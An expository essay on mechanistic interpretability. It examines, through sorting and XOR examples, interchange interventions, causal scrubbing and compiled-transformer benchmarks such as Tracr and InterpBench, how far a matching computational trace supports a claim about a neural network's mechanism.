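# How far a matching computational trace supports a claim about a neural network's mechanism

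## What a matching trace is meant to show

A neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another by passing them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The numbers each layer produces on the way to the output are the network's activations. Instead of writing the weights by hand, developers use a training procedure that adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. They can therefore read every number in a finished network and still not know how it gets its answers.

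Language models such as GPT-2 and Claude are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position. In each layer, several attention heads working in parallel carry information between positions, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) reworks the vector at each position separately. The heads and the MLP add their results to the existing vector, so a position's vector is a running total of everything the earlier layers added to it. The transformer uses the total at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

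Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens between a network's input and its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a network as an algorithm that training has found, in which different parts carry out different steps. It divides the work of recovering that algorithm into taking the network apart, guessing what each part does, and checking the guess. A mechanistic claim is a full statement of such a guess, specifying an algorithm and usually where in the network each step takes place. For example, "An attention head in the first layer works out what share of the brackets are opening ones" is a mechanistic claim, while "This network can tell whether brackets balance" only describes behaviour.

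Behaviour alone is poor evidence for a claim about a network's mechanism, because networks often use unfamiliar methods to reach the answers we expect. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of the hide than by the shape of the animal. So researchers work through the claimed algorithm, record the sequence of intermediate values it passes through (its trace), and measure how well these agree with what the network produces. If the trace matches, they infer that the network is running that algorithm. Two of the simplest programs in computer science show why this inference is only sometimes sound.

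### Two programs that sort

Insertion sort and selection sort both put a list in order from left to right, one pass at a time. Insertion sort takes the next item and moves it left to its place among the items before it. Selection sort finds the smallest unsorted item and swaps it into the next position. Given [3,1,2], insertion sort moves the 1 past the 3 and gets [1,3,2]. Selection sort swaps the 1 with the 3 and also gets [1,3,2]. After the second pass, both produce [1,2,3].

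| Comparison | Insertion sort | Selection sort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final output on [3,1,2] | [1,2,3] | [1,2,3] |
| List after the first pass on [3,1,2] | [1,3,2] | [1,3,2] |
| List after the first pass on [2,3,1] | [2,3,1] | [1,3,2] |
| Final output if someone overwrites the first-pass list with [2,3,1] | [1,2,3] | [2,1,3] |
| Final output on [2a,2b,1], sorting by number only | [1,2a,2b] | [1,2b,2a] |

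Final outputs are the easiest thing to compare and the least informative about mechanism. Both programs sort all six orderings of 1, 2 and 3 correctly, but so would a table that stored the six answers. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about LIME, a popular method that explains a model by fitting a simpler one to its outputs near a given input. LIME gives the same explanation for any two networks with the same behaviour, even if their internals differ, so its explanations give no information about the mechanism.

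Internal values can distinguish between candidate programs only on inputs where those values differ. Across the six orderings, insertion sort and selection sort hold the same list after the first pass in four cases and different lists in two, [2,3,1] and [3,2,1]. A researcher who tested only the other four would report a perfect trace match for the wrong program. The level of detail in the trace also matters. On [3,1,2], the lists match after the first pass, but selection sort makes two comparisons in that pass and insertion sort makes one, so a log of every comparison would distinguish the programs where a log of every pass would not. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, remarks that forcing sorting algorithms to match their memory state after every step would probably force them to be the same. This seems right if each step is as small as a single comparison and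 the inputs are varied.

A system can also hold a value without using it. Suppose a program sorts by selection and also runs insertion sort on a scratch copy that nothing else reads. Its memory contains insertion sort's complete trace on every input, but insertion sort contributes nothing to the answer. Networks may well carry unused information like this. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a line of work, which peaked between 2016 and 2019, that catalogued what a separate classifier could extract from a network's activations, such as parts of speech and sentence length. They add that researchers still need to think carefully about what follows from the mere presence of information.

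Comparing outputs after an intervention distinguishes the two programs. If we stop both after the first pass, overwrite the list with [2,3,1], and let them continue, insertion sort moves the 1 to the front and ends at [1,2,3]. Selection sort doesn't return to the first position, so it sorts only the last two items and ends at [2,1,3]. The scratch copy also fails this kind of test, because overwriting it doesn't change the output.

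Selection sort never produces [2,3,1] after its first pass, because that pass always puts the smallest item in front. The intervention shows that the second pass never revisits the first position, but it does so by putting the program into a state that no input could produce. This is harmless with a dozen lines of code, since anyone can read them and see what happens next. In a network, activations that no input produces may trigger behaviour that plays no part in normal operation. A failed prediction is then hard to interpret, because the claim may be wrong or may never have been about such states.

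New kinds of input can separate the programs without any intervention. One example is the list 2a, 2b, 1, where 2a and 2b are equal. Insertion sort keeps the equal items in their original order, selection sort reverses them by swapping the 1 with the 2a, and the stored table of six answers has no entry for the list. Predicting such cases is close to the main goal for Sharkey and colleagues, who define understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. But agreement on new inputs doesn't guarantee that a program will pass the other tests, and neither does agreement under intervention. For example, a program with a special branch for lists of more than a hundred items passes every test on short lists, including interventions.

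### The same question about people

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone studied the internals of a neural network. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked people to think aloud as they worked on puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a digit. They then wrote programs to solve the same problems and compared each program's trace with the transcript. The program had to try much the same things as the person in much the same order, including dead ends, not just get the answer. This is a match of internal values, as far as speech reveals them. Its weakness is that people report only part of what they do, and perhaps not accurately.

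Zenon Pylyshyn introduced the usual terms for this distinction. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm on the same representations. Dawson (2013), in *Mind Body World*, discusses weak equivalence alongside the Turing test, which evaluates a machine only by its conversation. Nobody could directly observe the steps of an algorithm in a brain, so evidence for strong equivalence had to be indirect, and much of it came from response times. Whether timing can distinguish two algorithms may depend on the input. Insertion sort and selection sort each make three comparisons on [3,1,2], so their running times would probably not distinguish them. Timing is more likely to distinguish them on a list of ten items already in order, where insertion sort makes nine comparisons and selection sort makes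 forty-five.

Pylyshyn also worried about models with many free parameters, which a modeller can adjust after the fact to fit whatever people do. He did not accept location as a substitute for an algorithm either. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, a set of class notes, he jokes that a reader of popular articles on brain scans would conclude that science knows where everything in the brain is, and therefore knows everything about the brain except how it thinks.

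John Anderson argued in 1978 that behaviour could not, even in principle, settle such questions for at least some pairs of theories. The dispute at the time was whether people store mental images as something like pictures or something like sentences. Suppose that in one theory the mind holds a state *s* and turns it into *P*(*s*) at each step. In a second theory, it holds *f*(*s*) instead, where *f* is a reversible code. At each step it decodes its state, applies *P* and encodes the result, so *f*(*s*) becomes *f*(*P*(*s*)). The two theories always predict the same behaviour, although their representations and processes differ. Similarly, a sorting program that stores every list backwards, and reverses it before and after each pass, gives the same output as one that stores lists in the normal order.

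Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions, and that one of the fallacies was assuming that an invertible function relates the corresponding states of rival theories. The two sorting programs support this objection. When selection sort holds [1,3,2] after its first pass, insertion sort may hold [1,3,2] or [2,3,1], depending on the input. When insertion sort holds [2,3,1], selection sort may hold [1,3,2] or [1,2,3]. No function therefore translates either program's states into the other's. Anderson's construction shows that a theory has equivalents that encode its states differently, but not that any two theories people actually argue about are equivalent in this way.

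*Human Problem Solving* had only speech as evidence, and the response-time studies had only timing. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that researchers cannot choose among competing computational models of the mind without evidence about the brain states that realise them. That kind of evidence is readily available for artificial networks. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and change every variable in a network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain, the weather or an economy. The problem of Anderson's code *f* remains, however, because researchers still have to decide which activations stand for which step of the algorithm, and they have some choice in how to do so.

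### The vocabulary of the tests

The rule that records this decision is called an alignment map. For the program that stores its lists backwards, the map is "read the stored list from right to left". For a network, it might be "this direction in the activations of layer 3 represents the running count". A poorly chosen map can hide structure that is there. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* names this as a clear limitation of methods in which the analyst has to work out which alignments to test.

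An interchange intervention replaces some of a network's activations on one input, the base, with those from another input, the source, and checks whether the output changes as the claim predicts. Every inserted value comes from a real run, although the resulting combination of values may be new. For example, after one pass of insertion sort, the base [3,1,2] has become [1,3,2], while the source [2,3,1] is unchanged and has 2 in its first cell. Putting that 2 in the first cell of the base run makes the list [2,3,2], and the final output is [2,2,3]. In selection sort, the first cell holds 1 after the first pass on either input, so the same replacement changes nothing and the output is [1,2,3].

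Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such replacements after which the network and the claimed algorithm give the same output. Suppose a network sorts by selection, but a researcher claims that it sorts by insertion. With six bases and six sources, there are 36 ways to replace the first cell, and the two programs agree after 20 of them. That is an IIA of 56%, low enough to reject the claim. If the researcher replaces the whole list instead, each program finishes sorting the source, and they agree all 36 times. The choice of what to replace has raised the IIA from 56% to 100%, though the claim is still false. In the extreme case, the base and source are the same input, and IIA reduces to accuracy on outputs, as Geiger and colleagues note.

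A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers believe produces a behaviour. For example, in a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, three attention heads appear to pass the result to the output. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* gives three testable criteria for a circuit: it should preserve the behaviour, the behaviour should be localised in it, and it should contain no unnecessary components.

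Faithfulness is how closely a circuit, or any other stand-in, reproduces the original network. The term means little unless we specify which aspect of the network is reproduced. The stored table of six answers perfectly reproduces selection sort's outputs on those six lists, but does not reproduce its internal values or mechanism at all. Geiger and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, with the right measure depending on the use. An explanation might need to be perfectly faithful on inputs where safety is at stake, but could be less faithful on others.

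An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests. Comparing lists after the first pass on [3,1,2] does not identify the sorting program, because two programs match. Adding [2,3,1] rules out one of them, but other programs that nobody has thought of might still match. To account for those, researchers need networks small enough that they can count every candidate explanation, such as tiny networks that compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

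### Two general schemes for testing a claim

Causal abstraction treats both the network and the claimed algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that any program fits this format. Geiger and colleagues define an alignment as a grouping of the network's variables into clusters, one for each variable of the algorithm, with a translation from the cluster's values to the variable's values. Variables that belong to no cluster are ignored. The algorithm *H* is an abstraction of the network *L* if, for every permitted intervention *i*, *τ*(*L* after *i*) = *H* after *ω*(*i*), where *τ* translates states and *ω* is the matching translation of interventions. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening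 on the algorithm. The equation covers every variable of the algorithm, including intermediate ones, so it is stricter than IIA, which compares only outputs. The false insertion-sort claim that scored 100% fails this test, because the translation would have to send selection sort's [1,3,2] to two different lists. The test cannot be applied to overwriting selection sort's list with [2,3,1], because the alignment that Geiger and colleagues construct for interchange interventions assigns no meaning to an intermediate state that no input produces.

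An abstraction can be exact and still too coarse to answer the question. Geiger and colleagues represent bubble sort, which swaps neighbouring items over repeated passes, as a causal model with variables for the comparisons and for the list after each pass. They then remove the comparisons and merge the passes, leaving a model that maps an unsorted list directly to a sorted one. Insertion sort and selection sort reduce to the same model. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* observes that researchers studying large language models aim in practice for approximate abstraction. Geiger and colleagues measure this with a score, such as IIA, that depends on the similarity measure, the interventions sampled and the method of averaging.

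Causal scrubbing instead scrambles whatever should not matter if the claim is true. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the researcher draws one graph of the network's computation and another of the claimed algorithm, and specifies which nodes correspond. Working back from the output, the procedure replaces each activation with its value on a randomly chosen input for which the claimed algorithm gives the corresponding node the same value. Activations that are irrelevant under the claim take their values from arbitrary inputs. Suppose the claim is that an activation records whether the first number of the input exceeds 3. Then replacing its value on (5,6,7) with its value on (8,0,4) should not reduce performance. The procedure makes all such swaps together, recursively, and the drop in performance measures how much the claim has missed.

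Redwood Research tried this on the bracket checker, counting the intact network's loss as 100% and the loss with shuffled labels as 0%. The hypothesis that three heads pass the verdict to the output, combined with an account of what information two of those heads use, scored 88%. Replacing that account with one for the third head gave 84%, and including both accounts lowered the score to 72%. Redwood Research concluded that the hypothesis was subtly wrong in several ways. The second trial concerned induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B" and a later "A" they favour "B". A simple account of them scored 35%. Several amendments, including letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised this to 86%.

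A high score does not prove the claim either. Redwood Research acknowledges that the procedure checks only whether the network's activations group the inputs in the way the algorithm's variables do, that it cannot separate two features which always occur together in the data, and that it may pass a claim which is false or incomplete in some important way. In the sorting example, if the false insertion-sort claim is about the list as a whole, every permitted swap gives selection sort another list of the same numbers, which it sorts correctly, so the claim gets a perfect score. If the claim is about each cell separately, some swaps produce lists such as [1,3,3], which selection sort cannot turn into the correct output. In later comments on the post, one author doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size, and the team regrets having been too confident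 about what the scores mean.

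## Transformers compiled from known programs

To measure how often a trace match supports a false claim, we need to know which algorithm the network runs. We had the code for the two sorting programs, but a trained network comes with no code to check against. One way to get a network with a known algorithm is to write the program first and then build a transformer that runs it.

### Turning a program into weights

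*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Every value in a RASP program is a sequence as long as the input. The programmer starts with `tokens` (the input itself) and `indices` (the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on) and makes new sequences from them. Elementwise operations treat each position separately, as an MLP does, so `indices + 1` on a two-letter word gives [1,2]. Two other operations, `select` and `aggregate`, together act as an attention head and move information between positions. `select` compares pairs of positions and records which ones meet a condition, and `aggregate` averages a sequence over the selected positions. If each position selects itself and everything before it, aggregating [10,20,30] gives [10,15,20]. RASP has no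 loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that converts RASP programs into transformer weights without training. The compiler first lists the values each variable could take. It then turns elementwise operations into MLPs and select-aggregate pairs into attention heads, and arranges them in layers so that each comes after whatever it depends on. Every variable gets its own directions in the vector at each position, which no other variable ever uses. A numerical variable takes up one direction, while a categorical variable takes up one for each possible value, with a 1 for the current value and 0 for the rest (a one-hot code). Because the compiler assigns these directions, it also supplies the alignment map.

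Lindner and colleagues' main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiled network keeps a vector of 14 numbers at each position. Twelve hold the input, including a constant 1, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The program predicts the following trace on the input x, a, c, x.

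| Stage | Where in the vector | x | a | c | x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | The `tokens` entry that equals 1 | `tokens:x` | `tokens:a` | `tokens:c` | `tokens:x` |
| Input | The `indices` entry that equals 1 | `indices:0` | `indices:1` | `indices:2` | `indices:3` |
| After the first MLP | `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the second attention layer | `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

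At the "c", for example, the attention head gives a weight of one third to each of the first three positions, so it averages 1, 0 and 0. The first attention layer and the second MLP do nothing, and are there only because the architecture alternates the two kinds of layer. A start marker before the input gives heads a position to attend to when a program selects none.

A rival program could count the x's so far (1, 1, 1, 2) and divide by the number of tokens so far (1, 2, 3, 4). Its output would be the same on every input, but the activations show that Tracr did not compile it, because no entry in the vector ever holds the count. The compiled program also predicts the results of interventions. If we replace the first `is_x` with its value from an input that begins with "a", the output should change to 0, 0, 0, 1/4.

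### Right answers from altered steps

Giving every variable its own directions requires many dimensions, so Lindner and colleagues tried to compress their networks. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix that maps the vector into fewer dimensions. The training penalised wrong outputs and any departure from the original activations at each layer. The network that computes the fraction of x's went from 14 dimensions to 6 with no loss of performance.

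A compiled program for sorting lists without duplicates still got almost every answer right after compression, but the average similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones stayed at about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each item's target position. The original network stores it as a one-hot code, while the compressed network seems to use a single number.

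The original and compressed networks both appear to work out where each item belongs and then move it there, so a claim about the mechanism at that level of detail probably still holds after compression, but a claim about how the network encodes the target position does not. Measuring accuracy does not reveal this change, and Lindner and colleagues concluded that the compiler's labels were no longer an exact ground truth for compressed networks.

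### Training a network to carry a given program

An alternative is to train an ordinary network and guide it towards the chosen program. Weiss and colleagues did this for a task in which the output at each position is the number of distinct tokens that occur as often as the token there. They trained a small transformer on the correct answers and on the attention patterns predicted by their RASP program. It reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention patterns closely matched the predicted ones. The match is good evidence about where the heads attend, but much weaker evidence about what information they carry.

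In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train a network using interchange interventions, a method called interchange intervention training (IIT). They start with a network compiled by Tracr and a new network with more attention heads, and assign each head and MLP of the compiled network to a component in the same layer of the new one. At each training step, they make the same swap in both networks, using the same base and source inputs, and adjust the new network's weights to bring its output closer to the compiled network's.

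IIT never intervenes on the components that have no counterpart in the program, and these can end up affecting the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a three-unit network whose first unit should compute 3*x* + 2. Suppose it does, but the second unit adds *x* to the output and the third subtracts it. When *x* = 1, the output is 5, and swapping in the first unit's value from *x* = 4 changes it to 14. Both results are correct, and accuracy and IIA are perfect. But swapping in the second unit's value from *x* = 4 changes the output from 5 to 8, although that unit has no role in the claimed algorithm.

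Gupta and colleagues' stricter version of IIT, SIIT, also swaps activations in the spare components and penalizes the network if it doesn't give the base input's correct answer. A third training term rewards correct answers without any intervention. They trained their 16 main networks until each scored 100% on IIA and 100% on its strict counterpart, the share of swaps in spare components that leave the output unchanged. In networks trained with plain IIT, many spare components affected the output even though IIA was also perfect. For later networks, the researchers swapped a random half of the spare components at once, because two components that compensate for each other can pass when swapped one at a time. The full collection, InterpBench, has 86 networks, 85 from RASP programs and one from a hand-coded circuit for a language task.

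Even in these networks, the ground truth has limits. Replacing a spare component's activations with their average over the dataset had almost no effect, as with swaps, but replacing them with zeros often had an effect. In the network that subtracts the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening ones, zeroing the median spare component changed the output on 75% of inputs. One explanation is that SIIT lets a spare component contribute a constant, which swapping preserves and zeroing removes.

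Replacing all the spare components with their averages at once also made the outputs less accurate. For the fraction-of-x task, where outputs range from 0 to 1, none stayed within 0.05 of the correct value and only 84% stayed within 0.25. Gupta and colleagues point out that such large interventions can push activations into states the network never normally reaches. They also accept that the effects of zeroing may mean the circuits are not entirely true. The specified circuit has therefore been tested as a description of the network's behavior under swaps like those used in training, but it is less certain under other interventions.

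### Scoring methods that look for circuits

When a network's circuit is known, researchers can score a circuit-finding method by the connections it gets right and wrong. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues did this for ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC starts at the output and works back through the network, replacing the signal at each connection with its value on a contrasting input. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. Raising the threshold gives a smaller circuit, usually with fewer false connections but also fewer true ones. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a method ranks a random true connection above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

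Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr networks, one that computes the fraction of x's and one that reverses a list. ACDC did poorly on both when it used activations from contrasting inputs. When it used zeros instead, it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. Tracr builds networks in which most activations are already zero, so zeroing an unused connection changes nothing, which probably explains the perfect recovery. Zeroing does affect spare components in InterpBench, so whether an intervention suits a network can depend on how the network was built.

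Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on their 16 main networks. Besides ACDC, they tested two versions of subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of a network to keep, and two of edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. ACDC clearly beat plain EAP: a randomly chosen one of its 16 AUROC scores would be higher than a randomly chosen one of EAP's about 91% of the time. The version of EAP that averages gradients over several points (EAP-IG) was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. ACDC also beat the version of subnetwork probing that selects whole components. Conmy and colleagues, however, had found those two methods about equally good on a handful of tasks, using reference circuits that people had mostly worked out by hand.

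More recent methods score well on this benchmark. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, trained a second neural network to recognise circuits, using 25 networks whose circuits were known, and tested it on 16 others. Its median AUROC was 0.946. A control that could not pass information between connections scored 0.926, so most of the method's performance came from assessing each connection separately.

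Most of the mistakes are missed connections, so a researcher using these circuits would be more likely to leave out a step than to invent one. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) breaks down the errors of three methods on 16 InterpBench networks. Missed connections made up 72% of the errors for EAP, 75% for EAP-IG and 81% for the paper's own method, CircuitLasso-linear. EAP-IG missed an average of 1.65 true connections per network, which implies that it added an average of about 0.5 false ones.

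When the true circuit is unknown, researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness to the network's outputs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests this practice by comparing pairs of same-sized circuits produced by the same method. On InterpBench, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was sometimes the worse of the two. The rate of such reversals ranged from 2.5% for EAP-IG to 16.2% for the version of subnetwork probing that selects connections. For ACDC, it was 8.4% when the evaluation filled in the missing parts with activations from other inputs, but 51.9% when it used zeros, which is about as unreliable as choosing at random. The constants that SIIT allows in spare components may explain some of the reversals with zeros, in which case the 51.9% figure would overstate the problem in other networks.

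### Are these networks too tidy?

Success on a compiled network may be weak evidence that a method works on networks that learned their own algorithms. In networks compiled by Tracr, most weights are zero and variables never share directions, so a method could do well by exploiting these properties. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement. They also note that a useful method could fail on compiled networks because it relies on features that only trained networks have.

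InterpBench answers part of this objection. For the fraction-of-x task, Gupta and colleagues compared the networks' weight distributions using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence from a normally trained network was 6.87 for Tracr and 0.16 for SIIT. They also deleted the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds and measured the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with normally trained networks was 0.80 for SIIT and 0.57 for Tracr. Circuits were also generally harder to recover with ACDC in SIIT networks than in Tracr ones.

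These networks have realistic weights, but each is tiny and runs one algorithm. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that includes language models, describes the tasks as relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand. A method's failure on InterpBench is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the method will fail elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails in such an easy setting will not work on the largest language models either, which seems too strong. They found that SIIT networks have unusually small gradients, possibly because of training to 100% on both intervention scores, and suggest that this could explain the poor results of plain EAP and subnetwork probing. These methods might do better on a network with normal gradients.

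### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

All these tests need someone to specify an algorithm or a circuit. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask the narrower question of whether two networks run the same algorithm, whatever it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets them compare families of networks instead of single ones. The difference matters because one network may fit several algorithms, as we will see with networks small enough for researchers to list every explanation.

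Their method, Congruity, makes variants of each network by changing only the parts that do not matter to the task. It measures how close two networks are by how well a linear transformation can turn one's activations into the other's. In each round, it checks whether the first network is at least as close to a variant of itself as to the second network, and does the same for the second. Let *s* be the number of checks that pass over *n* rounds. The score is 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|. If the networks run different algorithms, each should always be closer to its own variant, so *s*/*n* is 2 and the score is 0. If they run the same algorithm, their own variants should be closer only half the time, so *s*/*n* is about 1 and the score is close to 1.

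Sun and Toneva calibrated this on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six RASP programs, four that sort the list and check the result and two that look for duplicates by counting. Using Gupta and colleagues' technique, they trained 100 variants of each program, with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs barely distinguished them. Congruity was high between networks built from the same program, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The method thus recovered both the individual programs and the division between the two strategies. The experiment does not establish whether 0.43 is high enough for someone who regards all four sorting programs as the same algorithm.

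Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that relate the distance between two networks' representations, *d*, to the distance between the sets of networks that implement their interpretations. If *ε* bounds the second distance, then *ε* ≥ (*d* − *c*)/(*L* + 1), where *c* allows for differences in output and imperfect linear structure, and *L* limits how sharply the representations can change when the circuit changes. Very different representations therefore rule out closely equivalent interpretations, provided that *c* and *L* are small. Similar representations provide little information about a coarse interpretation, one that very different networks can implement, because the upper bound in this direction grows with the distance between the most dissimilar of those networks.

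Measuring congruity doesn't require a description of the algorithm, but it does require knowing which parts of a network are safe to change. In the permutation test, the variants came from programs that Sun and Toneva had written. For language models, they relied on published circuits for a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right name. The average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier reports that the two families use different circuits, but Sun and Toneva used those same reports to choose which parts to change, so the agreement is not an independent check.

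## XOR networks in which every explanation was counted

We know one algorithm that a compiled network runs, but not how many others would pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small MLPs to compute XOR, listed the candidate explanations and counted those that passed. Generally more than one passed, and often thousands did.

### Two formulas in one network

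*Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about this study, describes an XOR network simple enough to check by hand. Two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, feed three hidden neurons, which feed the output. Neuron *h*₁ equals *x*₁, *h*₂ equals *x*₂, and *h*₃ is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output is 1 when *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 2*h*₃ exceeds 1/2.

The post gives two accounts of what this network does, which we can name after their final steps:

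- The OR formula is (*x*₁ AND NOT *x*₂) OR (*x*₂ AND NOT *x*₁).
- The AND formula is (*x*₁ NAND *x*₂) AND (*x*₁ OR *x*₂), where NAND is true unless both inputs are true.

Each formula has two intermediate values, and we can read all four of them from the hidden neurons.

| *x*₁, *x*₂ | *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ | OR formula: *x*₁ AND NOT *x*₂ (*h*₁ − *h*₃) | OR formula: *x*₂ AND NOT *x*₁ (*h*₂ − *h*₃) | AND formula: NAND (1 − *h*₃) | AND formula: OR (*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃) | Output |
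| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both traces match the network on every possible input, but as with insertion sort and selection sort, no function translates either set of states into the other. The OR formula has the same intermediate values for (0,0) as for (1,1), while the AND formula has different values for those two inputs. The reverse is true for (0,1) and (1,0).

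Intervention distinguishes the two sorting programs but not these two formulas. There are 16 pairs of base and source inputs, and for each pair we can replace either of a formula's intermediate values while keeping the other fixed. The network's output matches the OR formula's after all 32 replacements, and the AND formula's after all 32 of its own, so both formulas have an IIA of 1. Both match because the output neuron tests whether *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 2*h*₃ exceeds 1/2. That quantity equals the sum of the OR formula's two values, and is also 1 less than the sum of the AND formula's two values. It therefore exceeds 1/2 exactly when at least one of the OR formula's values is true, and exactly when both of the AND formula's values are true.

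Swapping single neurons doesn't decide between the two formulas either. If we copy *h*₃ from (0,0) into a run on (1,1), the OR formula correctly predicts an output of 1, but the AND formula's "OR" value becomes 2, which is not a truth value. If we copy *h*₃ from (1,1) into a run on (0,1), the AND formula correctly predicts 0, but one of the OR formula's values becomes −1.

If we required each intermediate value to have its own neuron, both formulas would fail, because no single neuron holds "*x*₁ OR *x*₂" or "*x*₁ AND NOT *x*₂". So some of the ambiguity comes from letting the alignment map combine neurons. With no limit on the map, any algorithm can fit, as we will see with the equality task.

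### Two orders of search

Méloux and colleagues divide existing methods into two strategies. The first, "where-then-what", finds a circuit and then interprets it. The researcher deletes parts of the network and keeps the remainder if it has zero circuit error, meaning it still gives the right output on every input. The researcher then interprets the circuit's neurons as logic gates. An interpretation passes if the mapping is consistent, meaning the activations correspond to the values of the assigned gates on all inputs.

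"What-then-where" starts with an algorithm, such as one of the formulas above, and searches the network for places that could hold its variables. To pass, a candidate must reach an IIA of 1. This test is stricter than the one for a consistent mapping, which only has to describe the network as it normally runs.

In the hand-built network, circuit-first search would find a single circuit, because deleting one or more of the seven connections always breaks XOR. Only the interpretation of that circuit is ambiguous. In networks that learned XOR through training, the circuit itself can also be ambiguous.

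### What the counts were

In Méloux and colleagues' main example, 85 circuits had zero error. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, giving about 45,500 pairs of circuit and interpretation for one small network. When the researchers started from the algorithm instead, with only two candidate formulas, they found 159 minimal mappings with an IIA of 1. Testing just one of these mappings would have given a perfect score without revealing the other 158.

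These totals probably overstate the disagreement. Two of the formulas that Méloux and colleagues print differ only in which gates are negated. In the network above, we can read *h*₃ as computing AND, with on meaning true, or as computing NAND, with off meaning true. Few people would call these different algorithms, just as few would say that storing a list backwards changes the algorithm. If each of ten neurons can be read either way, one interpretation becomes 1,024. Merging such variants would presumably shrink the average of 535.8 considerably, but it would not make explanations unique in general, because the OR and AND formulas would remain separate.

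Méloux and colleagues found more valid explanations as they widened the networks' hidden layers. One median count rose from 38 to 910,000 and another from 8 to 3,700. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a handwritten-digit classifier.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but Méloux and colleagues report that neither this nor changing the length of training or the amount of noise eliminated the problem. The number probably fell because several tasks constrain each part of the network more than one task does. XOR alone has only four possible inputs, so a neuron that is either on or off can respond to them in only 16 ways, and many different explanations will fit by chance.

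*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up study of small MLPs on Boolean tasks, supports the same conclusion. Networks with wider hidden layers had significantly more equivalent circuits. On simpler tasks, the networks had one causal pathway but increasingly redundant circuits. This suggests that a long list of circuits may contain many versions of the same pathway.

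Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in untrained networks. This can happen because a network with random weights still computes something by some sequence of steps. Finding an explanation that passes is therefore not, on its own, evidence that training produced an algorithm. To support that claim, a researcher would need to show that the explanation fits the trained network better than it fits a control model.

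### Should the simplest explanation win?

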